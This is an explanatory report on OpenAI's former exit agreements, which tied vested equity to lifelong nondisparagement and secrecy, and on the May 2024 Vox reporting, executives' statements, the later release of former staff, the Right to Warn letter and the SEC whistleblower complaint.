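# OpenAI's exit agreements, the May 2024 Vox reports and the company's channels for raising concerns

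## How OpenAI's exit agreement made earned equity depend on silence

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, pays its staff partly in salary and partly in equity, a stake in the business. Until May 2024, it asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement, formally the General Release and Separation Agreement, promising never to criticise the company or reveal the promise itself. Anyone who refused risked losing the equity they had already earned. Kelsey Piper made the practice public in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day, and the company later released most former staff from the promise.

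The threat worked because OpenAI paid people partly in equity. Employees at a start-up usually earn equity in portions, each of which "vests" once they have worked for an agreed time. When they leave, they normally give up the unvested part and keep the vested part for good. In a second story, on 22 May 2024, Vox compared taking back vested equity to reclaiming salary already paid.

OpenAI at the time granted employees profit participation units (PPUs), which are claims on future profits, instead of the stock options or shares that other technology companies offer, according to Sherwood News. OpenAI capped the growth of a unit at ten times its original value, so a grant worth $2 million could never be sold for more than $20 million, and new hires could not sell for their first two years. Start-up workers often accept a lower salary for the chance of a large gain later, as Business Insider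 described. At OpenAI, equity often made up most of a person's expected pay, according to Vox. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that the company's valuation climbed past $80 billion after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that many early employees held units worth millions.

Staff could not easily turn those millions into cash. OpenAI is a private company, so they cannot sell on a stock exchange, and any transfer without the company's written consent is void, as OpenAI (2025) warned in *Unauthorized OpenAI Equity Transactions*. In practice they could sell only through tender offers, which a private company arranges so that holders can sell some of their equity. Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, described one that took months to negotiate, in which outside investors bought the staff's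 profit units. By June 2024 OpenAI had held three rounds, the first in mid-2021. The third valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

People who had left came second in these rounds. CNBC found that former staff typically sold months after current staff, and that in at least two rounds they could sell at most $2 million each, against $10 million for those still at the company. People who had gone to a competitor sold outside the tender altogether, in separate deals with OpenAI or with buyers it had approved. OpenAI's stated reason was that the law obliged it to share certain information with every seller in the same tender, and it did not want rivals' employees reading its finances. (It had loosened these rules by the time of a sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank in December 2024, according to Goldman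 (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*.)

The dependence has outlasted the exit agreement. In July 2026, Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own company, said that his locked-up equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was trying not to think about it (Roytburg, 2026).

### From joining to leaving

Much of the trouble came from the term "general release", which means a promise to give up legal claims against the other party, here the former employer. Someone who signs one can no longer sue over, say, an unpaid bonus, but can still write an article about how badly the company is run. A nondisparagement clause would prevent that article, because it is a promise not to criticise the company, even with true or public information. Employers often put both into one document, but a person can agree to the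 first without the second.

When they joined OpenAI, staff accepted equity terms that required them to sign a general release within 60 days of leaving. If they didn't sign, the company would cancel their units, including vested ones. Few people gave this short line much thought, and even a careful reader could have expected the release to be only a waiver of claims.

The document employees received on leaving was much longer. Besides the waiver, it contained promises to settle disputes by private arbitration and not to poach, a "non-interference" clause, and the two lifelong promises that caused the scandal. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main passages. The leaver agrees not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Although defamation normally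 requires a false statement, the clause also covers disparaging and derogatory statements, which can be true, so an accurate complaint could count as a breach. The leaver also accepts unlimited liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach.

The scope of the non-interference clause is less clear. According to the LessWrong post, it banned any action that might make OpenAI less valuable, which would cover much ordinary work on AI regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the clause was only meant to stop people from taking the company's business relationships with them. His reading fits the text better, since the clause lists employees, suppliers, vendors and investors. The ban on disparagement applied under either reading.

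The nondisclosure clause required departing employees to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". Piper reported that even acknowledging its existence was a violation. A new hire who wondered what OpenAI meant by the line about a general release therefore could not find out from anyone who had signed one.

OpenAI's ban on criticism came before its threat to equity. The LessWrong post traces the ban back to at least 2017, when OpenAI was only a nonprofit and had no equity to grant. One person who worked there that year replied to the post that their exit agreement contained no threat to equity. OpenAI introduced the threat along with the units, from 2019.

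OpenAI made the threat explicit in a separation letter sent with the agreement. To keep their vested units, holders were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days." In return for all these promises, the agreement that Vox published lists only one benefit for the departing employee, which is keeping the equity that had already vested.

### Seven days, then a different threat

Sixty days is enough time to find a lawyer, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination papers expired after seven. In the spring of 2024, one employee asked for another week, and a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When a second employee asked for two more weeks, the company warned that failing to sign "could impact your equity" and gave the assurance that it was "just doing things by the book".

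It is unclear what rule required departing employees to sign within seven days. The letter allowed 60 days, and nothing in the equity terms that Vox described would have cancelled anyone's units on the eighth day. But employees without legal advice were poorly placed to notice the discrepancy, and most of them signed.

One former employee turned down the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers, so the seven-day expiry was not final, at least for him. In the new papers, OpenAI replaced the threat of cancelling his equity with a limit on selling it. If he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale the company might arrange. CNBC saw the same wording, along with a condition that sellers must comply with all applicable company policies, "as determined by OpenAI".

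OpenAI drew both threats from the founding papers of the holding company that handles its equity, which Altman signed in April 2023. According to Vox, these papers contain:

- a clause under which vested equity disappears if a former employee does not sign a general release within 60 days;
- a power to reduce the vested equity of anyone the company dismisses to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion";
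- a power to decide which employees may take part in a tender offer.

OpenAI's power over dismissed staff is the harshest of these, because signing the release offers no obvious protection against it. Its power over tender offers is the most useful to the company, because it applies to everyone and does not expire. Someone who signed in 2022 and still held units in 2024 needed OpenAI's permission to sell them, and so had a reason to stay on good terms with the company whatever the agreement required.

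CNBC found another power in a document about Aestas, a company that OpenAI had set up to manage the share sales. OpenAI could buy out a former employee's interest at any time for cash at "Fair Market Value". Former staff recalled that with every grant they had to send the US tax authority a form giving the fair market value as $0. That form alone probably didn't let OpenAI take the units for nothing, because a claim on future profits alone can reasonably be valued at $0 on the day of the grant and be worth a lot five years later. Still, given the rest of the paperwork, the staff who asked OpenAI about it had reason to. The company said that it had never cancelled vested equity and never required a repurchase at $0.

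### A worked example

Suppose an engineer named Maya leaves OpenAI in early 2024 with vested units worth $2 million at the latest tender price.

If she signs, she keeps the units and can ask to sell them in the next round, but OpenAI has to let her into it. The limit for former staff has been $2 million, so a single round may be enough. She can no longer criticise OpenAI in public or tell a journalist why she is silent.

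If she refuses and OpenAI carries out its first threat, she loses her units, worth $2 million, after day 60. She may say what she likes, as long as she doesn't reveal the trade secrets she promised to protect when she joined.

If Maya refuses and OpenAI carries out its second threat instead, the company's books still show $2 million of units in her name. But OpenAI will not let her sell them in a tender offer, and a private sale would be void without the company's consent. The units could still pay out if OpenAI listed on a stock exchange or distributed its profits, but she might wait a long time. CTech reported in 2026 that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing that June, was reportedly considering a delay, and was still using tender offers in the meantime. By then, Maya would have gone more than two years without access to the money.

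In that last case, Altman could truthfully say, as he did publicly on 18 May 2024, that "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity", because clawing back means taking units away and Maya still has hers. Piper made this point in her second story, and it is why a promise only about cancellation could not reassure people who still held units.

OpenAI says it has not shut anyone out of share sales for refusing to sign. In May, a spokesperson told Vox that former employees had been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but did not say whether this included people who had refused to sign. By June, the company had told CNBC that all eligible current and former staff had been offered sales at the same price whatever they had signed. However, OpenAI decides who is eligible, and it could offer someone the same price but a much lower limit on how much they can sell.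 Vox and CNBC documented a threat to exclude people, but neither described a case in which OpenAI had done so.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-known person to refuse the agreement. He joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI generally smarter than humans). He did not sign because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI later, though he was not sure at the time what he would want to say or whether the sacrifice was worth it.

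He found the units hard to value, but estimated that they made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. TIME put the equity at about $2 million. If both figures are roughly right, losing the units would have left the family with about $350,000 or less.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign preserved only his right to give an opinion of the company and to say openly that the exit agreement existed. The second right mattered because people who had signed could not confirm the agreement's existence. He still could not publish what he had learned inside OpenAI, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining applied after he left.

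Kokotajlo believed he had given up his equity, and Piper's first story reported that he had. After publication, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. If that is accurate, he never lost his units. Piper's sources close to the company saw the statement as a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

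### Whether the agreement would have held up in court

No court is known to have ruled on these agreements, so the question has to be argued from general principles, and OpenAI's position looks weak on those principles.

A contract normally binds only if each side gets something of value for its promise, which lawyers call consideration. Promising not to take something a person already owns gives that person nothing. On this view, a departing employee owned her units from the day they vested, so OpenAI gave her nothing for her silence by letting her keep them, and her promise does not bind her.

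OpenAI could reply that she never owned the units outright, because she had agreed on joining that they would lapse without a release, so letting her keep them did give her something of value. This is a decent argument for the release but a much weaker one for the ban on criticism, because the joining terms mentioned only a general release, which ordinarily means a waiver of claims. If OpenAI had been free to put any terms it liked under that heading, it could also have demanded half of her future salary, and "vested" would have meant very little. If the phrase has its ordinary meaning, she owed OpenAI only a waiver, and her own lawyer could have drafted one without the other terms.

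OpenAI's legal position could still hold if the equity terms define "general release" more broadly than usual, because people are generally held to definitions in contracts they sign. It could also hold if OpenAI offered some departing employees a real benefit, such as a promise not to disparage them in return, but the agreement that Vox described contained no such benefit.

The lawyers reporters consulted were more willing to judge OpenAI's conduct than the validity of its contract. Piper spoke to four experts in employment and labour law, and one of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". That comment concerns what employers normally do and leaves open whether the contract was valid. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, gave CNBC a milder opinion about access to share sales. He thought OpenAI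 was playing hardball but was far from alone, since private companies generally keep wide discretion over repurchases. OpenAI may have changed its threat when the man with a lawyer pushed back because the power to keep him out of a tender offer was easier to defend than the power to cancel equity he had earned.

Several laws also limit what an employer can put into such a document, but none clearly protects someone who wants to write in a newspaper that OpenAI is being reckless but lawful. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to act together over pay and conditions, ruled against severance agreements with broad nondisparagement and confidentiality clauses. The law it enforces does not cover supervisors, so a research manager at OpenAI could not have relied on the ruling. It might not have helped a junior researcher much either if the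 complaint was about the dangers of future AI models rather than working conditions. California protects people who disclose workplace conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. Whistleblower Network News argued that agreements like OpenAI's break a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, against impeding reports to it.

A contract that might not hold up in court can still keep people quiet, because testing it means risking a lawsuit with no cap on damages against the company that controls your savings. But one signer, who later worked at METR, which evaluates AI models, replied to the LessWrong post that they had never worried about the financial penalties. They had always assumed that the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and recent legal advice had found the whole agreement unlikely to be enforceable. Signing probably still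 had some effect, because the signer wanted AI companies to trust them to keep agreements. Ordinary confidentiality duties, and the many informal ways a company can make life harder for its critics, seemed to this signer to hold back more criticism than the nondisparagement clause did.

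## What Vox published in May 2024 and what OpenAI's leaders said they knew

On Monday 13 May 2024, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, resigned later that week, as did Jan Leike. They had led the superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI far more capable than people. Sutskever had also taken part in the board's short-lived firing of Altman the previous November, so outsiders wanted to know why he was leaving.

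Neither Sutskever nor Leike explained much at first. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI, and Leike wrote only "I resigned." That Friday morning, Leike added that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Other former staff kept quiet, and people began to guess at the reason.

### The first story and Altman's apology

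Piper offered a reason in her first story, published later that Friday, 17 May. She had seen the exit agreement and reported its lifelong ban on criticism, its secrecy and its threat to vested equity. She said people who signed and later broke the terms could also lose that equity. Kokotajlo was her only named example. OpenAI did not answer her request for comment before publication.

The copy of the agreement that Vox later published supports her report of the ban and of the penalty for people who signed and then spoke. In paragraph 11, OpenAI (2024) reserved the right to recover its legal fees from anyone in breach, along with whatever it had given them under the agreement, including equity. The secrecy clause is narrower than she reported. She wrote that even admitting the agreement existed was a breach, but paragraph 10 makes only its "terms and monetary settlement amount" confidential.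 At least one former employee had understood the secrecy promise as broadly as she did. In a post that Fortune (2024) quoted at the end of May, this person described signing a nondisparagement agreement a little over a year earlier, "with non-disclosure about the agreement itself".

Piper's explanation for the silence that week is less certain. The agreement accounts well for the silence of people who had left earlier and signed it. But she did not report whether Sutskever or Leike had signed anything, and Leike had openly criticised the company that same morning.

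Altman replied on X on Saturday afternoon, a little more than a day after the story appeared. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged "a provision about potential equity cancellation in our previous exit docs". He said the company should never have had it in any document and was already changing the wording. He took the blame and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. He also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

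Piper took "this" in Altman's last sentence to mean the provision, so that he was denying he knew the company's papers threatened anyone's equity. That is the natural reading, since he had just been writing about the provision. He could also have meant that he did not know what OpenAI was telling people as they left, which is a narrower denial and much harder to test. His promise covered people who refused to sign, but it did not mention those who had signed and might later break the terms.

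Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a fuller account in an internal message leaked to Vox. He wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019, that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay in catching it "is on me".

On Kwon's account, people inside OpenAI knew about the problem by roughly the middle of April, several weeks before Piper wrote about it. This fits Altman's statement that a change was under way. It also means that Altman, if he was in fact unaware of the problem, learned of it before 18 May, but neither he nor Kwon said when. It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept pressing people after discovering the problem, because Vox dated one of the emails refusing extra time only to "this spring", which could be before or after the discovery.

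### The second story

Vox published Piper's second story on Wednesday 22 May. By then she had hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and she ended the article by describing how she had worked through them.

Piper was first surprised by the line in the exit agreement that let departing employees keep their already vested equity in return for signing. She was surprised again by the new papers OpenAI had sent to the man who hired a lawyer, in which it replaced its first threat with another without defending the first. OpenAI cited the holding company's agreement as its authority, so she read that too, and it did seem to give the company wide power to take equity back or block its sale. She scrolled down to see who had set it up and found three signatures, all Altman's. That Sunday night, presumably 19 May, the day after his apology, she messaged her boss to ask for a call.

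The document was OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), dated 10 April 2023. It is the contract between the holding company and its members, the people and entities with a stake in it. Altman signed it three times, in effect for both sides. He signed once for OpenAI GP, the OpenAI company that manages Aestas, and twice more because OpenAI GP also had authority to sign for the members.

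Piper presented her findings to OpenAI and published the key documents with the article. The next day, Vox added three versions of the exit papers. Readers could use these documents to check who had signed what.

| Document | Who signed | Vested equity | Criticism of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding company agreement, April 2023 | Altman | Cancelled unless the leaver signs a general release within 60 days | Not mentioned in the release clause |
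| Separation letter, 2024 | Diane Yoon, vice president of people, and Kwon | Leaver must sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep it | Not mentioned |
| Exit agreement, 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer, according to Vox | Kept in return for signing, and recoverable after a breach | Banned, with no end date |

Under paragraph 24, the exit agreement was void if the employee did not sign it within seven days. The representative who refused one departing employee an extra week was applying OpenAI's standard text, so the rush is hard to blame on an overzealous individual in HR.

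On one point, the published text of the Aestas agreement is narrower than the article. Piper wrote that OpenAI could reduce the vested equity of any employee it dismissed to zero. The agreement allowed this only for a member removed on one of several listed grounds, the broadest being a good-faith finding that keeping the person as a member would be "materially adverse" to the company. An ordinary dismissal would not have been enough by itself. But OpenAI made the finding, so the restriction may not have reassured many people.

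### What the signatures prove

An executive who signs a document approves it and binds the company to it, but he may not have read every clause, may have forgotten one a year later, and may not know what HR tells people who resign. How much his signature proves about what he knew therefore depends on what he signed and how easily he could have missed the clause.

Altman can reasonably argue that he missed the clause, which is on page 51 of a long, technical contract. The contract was also "amended and restated", so it replaced an earlier version, and if Kwon was right about 2019, the lawyers had probably carried the clause over from older terms. A busy chief executive might ask only what had changed before signing.

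Altman could also have read the whole clause without learning that OpenAI was using it to stop people from criticising the company. The clause requires a release of claims about events up to the day the person leaves, which is an ordinary waiver, and does not contain the lifelong ban on criticism. But OpenAI reserved the right to insist on a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and that wording may have let it add the ban.

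However, this defence doesn't quite fit the apology. Altman apologised for the provision on cancelling equity, which is the subject of the clause he signed. He did not write that he knew about that clause but was unaware of the ban on criticism. He also described the provision as something in the exit documents, but OpenAI had written it into the contract that created and governed the staff's units, under its own heading, "Release of Claims".

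Altman's signature is compatible with four explanations: he signed without taking in the clause, he had forgotten it, he meant something narrower by "this" than most readers thought, or he was not telling the truth. Piper wrote cautiously that the documents "complicate" the leaders' claim. Gizmodo went further and reported that they suggest Altman knew, which is more than a signature can establish. Emails from the drafting of the 2023 agreement, or testimony from the lawyers who prepared it, would be better evidence.

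Kwon's position is more awkward. The separation letter is little more than a page long, and the requirement to sign within 60 days "in order to retain such Units" appears in plain English in the middle. The letter gives Kwon's title as general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. His signature probably also had a legal function, because he signed for OpenAI GP and OpenAI used the same letter to formally declare the leaver a "Withdrawn Member", the status that starts the 60-day period under the holding company agreement.

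Even so, Kwon may have been telling the truth when he wrote that the team had only recently caught the problem. He may have stopped reading a letter he signed each time someone resigned, or he may have known the sentence well and only later seen what was wrong with attaching a ban on criticism to it. The published copy gives only the year, 2024, so he could have signed it before or after his team's discovery. But he cannot easily claim that the threat was hidden in documents that people like him never saw.

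If Vox is right, Lightcap signed the exit agreement, the worst of the three documents. It is the only one in the table that links equity to the ban on criticism, and it addresses equity in its first numbered paragraph. Neither Vox nor Bloomberg reported any claim by Lightcap that he had not known about its terms.

The strongest evidence that somebody understood the system is the second set of papers drawn up for the man with a lawyer. Whoever wrote them had gone through the company's powers over equity and picked a different one. This looks much more like a decision than an old clause that nobody had noticed. Vox could not establish who had authorised the decision.

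### OpenAI's answers and Todor Markov's declaration

Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the holding company's papers without Altman's knowledge. The company did not answer directly but sent a statement from Kwon, who apologised for the distress caused to "great people who have worked hard for us" and promised to fix the problem as quickly as possible. Vox also asked whether Altman's public statements contradicted his signature, and OpenAI did not respond. That evening the company sent a longer statement promising to release most former staff from the ban on criticism. The company said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", but it did not say who had known about the language before.

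Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions from staff about the agreements at OpenAI's regular weekly meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), which relied on one unnamed person. Bloomberg did not report what the three said.

In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Todor Markov, a former researcher who worked at OpenAI in spring 2024, added his own three-page sworn declaration. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit agreements and his part in them.

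Markov based this on the order of events. According to Futurism's account of the declaration, Altman told an all-hands meeting that he had not known about the clause, and Vox published the documents with his signature immediately afterwards. Futurism also wrote that staff signed the clause early in their employment, which is wrong. The Decoder gave the same order of events. The meeting may have been the one on 22 May, because Vox's second story came out that day, but neither account gives a date.

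If Markov's memory is accurate, Altman repeated his denial to his own staff, who could ask him what he meant, so the denial was more than one ambiguous sentence on X. Markov's account is much less useful for judging whether the denial was false. He reasoned from the signature, as Piper's readers could, and the press accounts do not mention him seeing Altman discuss the clause before May 2024.

He had interests on both sides. He had gone to work for Anthropic, a competitor, and he plainly thought badly of Altman by then. But he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI's statement did not respond directly to his allegations about Altman and dealt only with the company's nonprofit structure. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, later refused to accept the former employees' brief, on the grounds that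 it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her.

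## The release of former staff and what it left in force

On 23 May 2024, the day after Piper's second story, OpenAI wrote to its former employees. It acknowledged that when they left, they might have heard that they had to sign a general release with a nondisparagement clause to keep their vested units. OpenAI said it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

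This promise was wider than Altman's of five days earlier, because it also protected people who had signed and might now break the terms.

OpenAI also promised not to enforce the nondisparagement and nonsolicitation terms that people had signed. Nonsolicitation terms bar poaching, such as recruiting former colleagues. Quartz reported that OpenAI told CNBC it would remove the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers, so people who left later would not face the same choice.

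OpenAI's promise not to enforce the clause was probably good enough for most people, though it was formally weaker than a new contract without the clause. OpenAI asked for nothing in return, so the promise arguably lacked consideration, the same defect that may undermine the exit agreement itself. But courts often hold a company to a written assurance that someone has reasonably relied on, and OpenAI would have had a hard time suing a former employee for doing what it had just told her she could do.

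Neither Bloomberg nor CNBC reported any promise about the exit agreement's other terms, which included the waiver of legal claims, the duty to arbitrate disputes, the non-interference clause and the requirement to keep the agreement's terms secret. The secrecy requirement mattered much less by then, because anyone could read the agreement on Vox's website.

### The exception for mutual agreements

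OpenAI said it would release former staff "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Under a mutual provision, the company and the employee each promise not to criticise the other. A departing executive might want this so that the company cannot blame her for a failed project.

OpenAI had some reason to treat these mutual agreements differently, since it had also given up its own freedom to criticise. Still, it could have released the former employees from their promises while keeping its own. The exception may matter more than the number of people it covers suggests, because those with enough bargaining power to get a mutual agreement were probably senior and are likely to know a lot about how OpenAI makes decisions. Their agreements are also more likely to hold up in court than the standard one.

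The exception probably explains why Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had released "a majority of past employees" rather than all of them. Bloomberg gave no figure. OpenAI had also said it was contacting people who had signed the standard exit agreement, which left some doubt about anyone who had negotiated different terms. A handful of former employees publicly confirmed receiving the message. The others' silence is hard to interpret, since they may have mutual agreements or may just not want to discuss an old employer.

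OpenAI later described the release in two ways. NDTV reported that Kwon wrote to five US senators on 31 July, saying the company would not enforce nondisparagement agreements except mutual ones. Within days, spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The Washington Post (2024) that OpenAI had voided the provisions "for all current and former employees" in May. She most likely left out the exception for brevity, as Kwon had just repeated it in writing.

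### Access to share sales

The May message withdrew the threat to cancel vested units, but the press accounts mention no promise about the threat to keep people out of tender offers. OpenAI loosened its sales rules in a document that it shared through its equity software in the week before 24 June 2024. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports that the document gave current and former staff the same sales limit. OpenAI also opened the official tender offers to people who had gone to competitors. It promised not to enforce the clause that let it buy out a former employee at "fair market value", and to rewrite its documents to match. Current staff kept one advantage, which is that OpenAI will cut back former staff first if holders want to sell more than investors have agreed to buy.

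Later sales suggest that OpenAI has largely kept to these rules. Fortune reported that each participant in the SoftBank offer of December 2024 could sell up to $10 million in shares, five times the old limit for former staff. It also noted that Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI and now run its competitor Anthropic, might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they held. By August 2025, current and former employees were planning to sell about $6 billion in shares at a $500 billion valuation, according to *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025).

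In June 2024 OpenAI had not said whether former staff could join its donation rounds, in which holders give equity to charity and receive a tax benefit. It later let them take part, according to Feedbagel's undated summary, *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

A company can change a policy more easily than a contract, and the senators who received Kwon's letter had asked about this. In their letter of 22 July, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), they asked OpenAI to remove any other provision that it could use to penalise staff who raised concerns in public, such as the power to keep people from selling in tender offers. Kwon replied that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, but he did not answer the request about other provisions.

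Kwon's reply is puzzling, because the June policy would have been a better answer. By then, shutting a critic out of a sale would have embarrassed OpenAI badly, so it had little to gain from leaving the possibility open. Kwon may have reused a statement the lawyers had already approved, or the company may have wanted to keep its discretion.

OpenAI was clearer about its power to cancel equity. Altman wrote on X on 1 August that the company had "voided" the provisions that gave it this right in May, according to The Washington Post. In the part of the May message that Bloomberg quoted, OpenAI had promised only not to use the right. According to a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024), Kwon said that OpenAI told staff about the changes in May, then sent a second notice and updated the relevant documents in July.

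### The "Right to Warn" letter

After the release, former staff could say what they thought of OpenAI but still could not publish what they had learned there. On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that broad confidentiality agreements still kept staff at AI companies from voicing their concerns, except to the companies that might be failing to address them. They thought ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

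They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
- Current and former staff will have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- The company will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
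- The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI's May message had met part of the first demand. The demand went further, because the word "hindering" would also cover a refusal to let people sell their equity.

The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept. AI companies have legitimate secrets, and an employee with poor judgement could publish information that helps a competitor or someone dangerous. The signatories partly met this objection by agreeing that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first, and that they should not release confidential information unnecessarily. But the signatories did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, and an employee and her company would probably disagree.

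Thirteen people signed the letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, who had all left OpenAI, signed by name. The other six OpenAI signatories were anonymous, and four of them still worked at the company. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

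Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the group called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. This is a fair complaint, because readers can't judge a danger that the group doesn't describe. But signatories who meant to respect their confidentiality agreements could hardly have described it, so the lack of detail is weak evidence about whether OpenAI was reckless.

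### The complaint to the SEC

Other insiders raised the narrower question of whether OpenAI's agreements stopped staff from reporting to the government. One or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their lawyer described the complaint in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) and said that his firm had followed it with a letter to the SEC's chairman on 1 July 2024. The Washington Post reported on the letter on 13 July.

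Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's press release *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations. OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Staff needed the company's consent to disclose confidential information to federal authorities. They could not disclose agreements that themselves broke securities law. They also had to give up the money the government pays successful whistleblowers, which Congress created to encourage reports and support the people who make them.

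The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure clause, fine the company for each improper one, and require it to tell all past and current staff about their rights and correct its culture of secrecy. Their complaint covered agreements that people signed to get a job and those they signed on leaving. The details remain confidential, so outsiders cannot compare each allegation with the clause it concerns.

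The rule at issue is SEC Rule 21F-17 (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). Nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. That includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report. The rule makes an exception for some information related to the legal representation of a client.

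OpenAI could have broken the SEC's Rule 21F-17 even with a clause that no court would enforce. Suppose that Maya, the engineer in the earlier example, had signed the exit agreement and later suspected that OpenAI was misleading investors about its safety tests. In a contract dispute, a court would decide whether her promise bound her and what she owed for breaking it. Under Rule 21F-17, the SEC would consider whether OpenAI had done anything to impede her from reporting her suspicion.

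The law firm Allen Matkins points out in *What, If Anything, Impedes The SEC’s Whistleblower Rule?* that the rule also does not require intent to impede. OpenAI's leaders therefore could not defend the company simply by showing that they had not known about the clauses. The company probably could not rely on being private either, since Whistleblower Network News reported that the SEC's rules cover privately held companies.

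But the rule protects only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. Maya could not use it to defend an interview with a newspaper. The rule also would not cover a report about a dangerous AI model unless the danger was connected to securities law, for example because OpenAI had lied to investors about it.

OpenAI replied that its policies protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms, according to the Associated Press. Removing those terms dealt with only the first of the four allegations. Correcting a contract also does not necessarily prevent a penalty. In 2015 the SEC penalised the contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement that required staff to get permission before discussing an internal matter, even though KBR had agreed to fix the wording. KBR paid $130,000, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule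 21F-17 Violations*. A fine of that size would be negligible for OpenAI, although J.P. Morgan paid $18 million in January 2024 for breaking the same rule. A direct notice to every former employee would probably have done more good than a fine of either size.

The SEC has taken no publicly known action over OpenAI's agreements. An SEC spokesperson would not say whether the complaint existed, NDTV reported. The SEC was already investigating OpenAI before the Vox stories, but that inquiry followed the old board's statement in November 2023 that Altman had not been "consistently candid", according to a report carried by the American Bankruptcy Institute.

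Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, had received the whistleblowers' letter, and his staff asked OpenAI for records twice in July. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman requesting copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. These figures would have helped to test the allegation about prior consent. When The Washington Post reported on his letter, OpenAI had not yet provided the records his staff had requested. Grassley later introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which his office presented as a response to restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements at AI companies.

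A week after Grassley's letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, asked for copies of the May and July notices. Kwon had told the senators that OpenAI's employee handbook let staff report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked which would govern if the handbook conflicted with an agreement an employee had signed. They set a deadline of 22 August, but no public answer from OpenAI is known.

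## OpenAI's Integrity Line and Raising Concerns Policy

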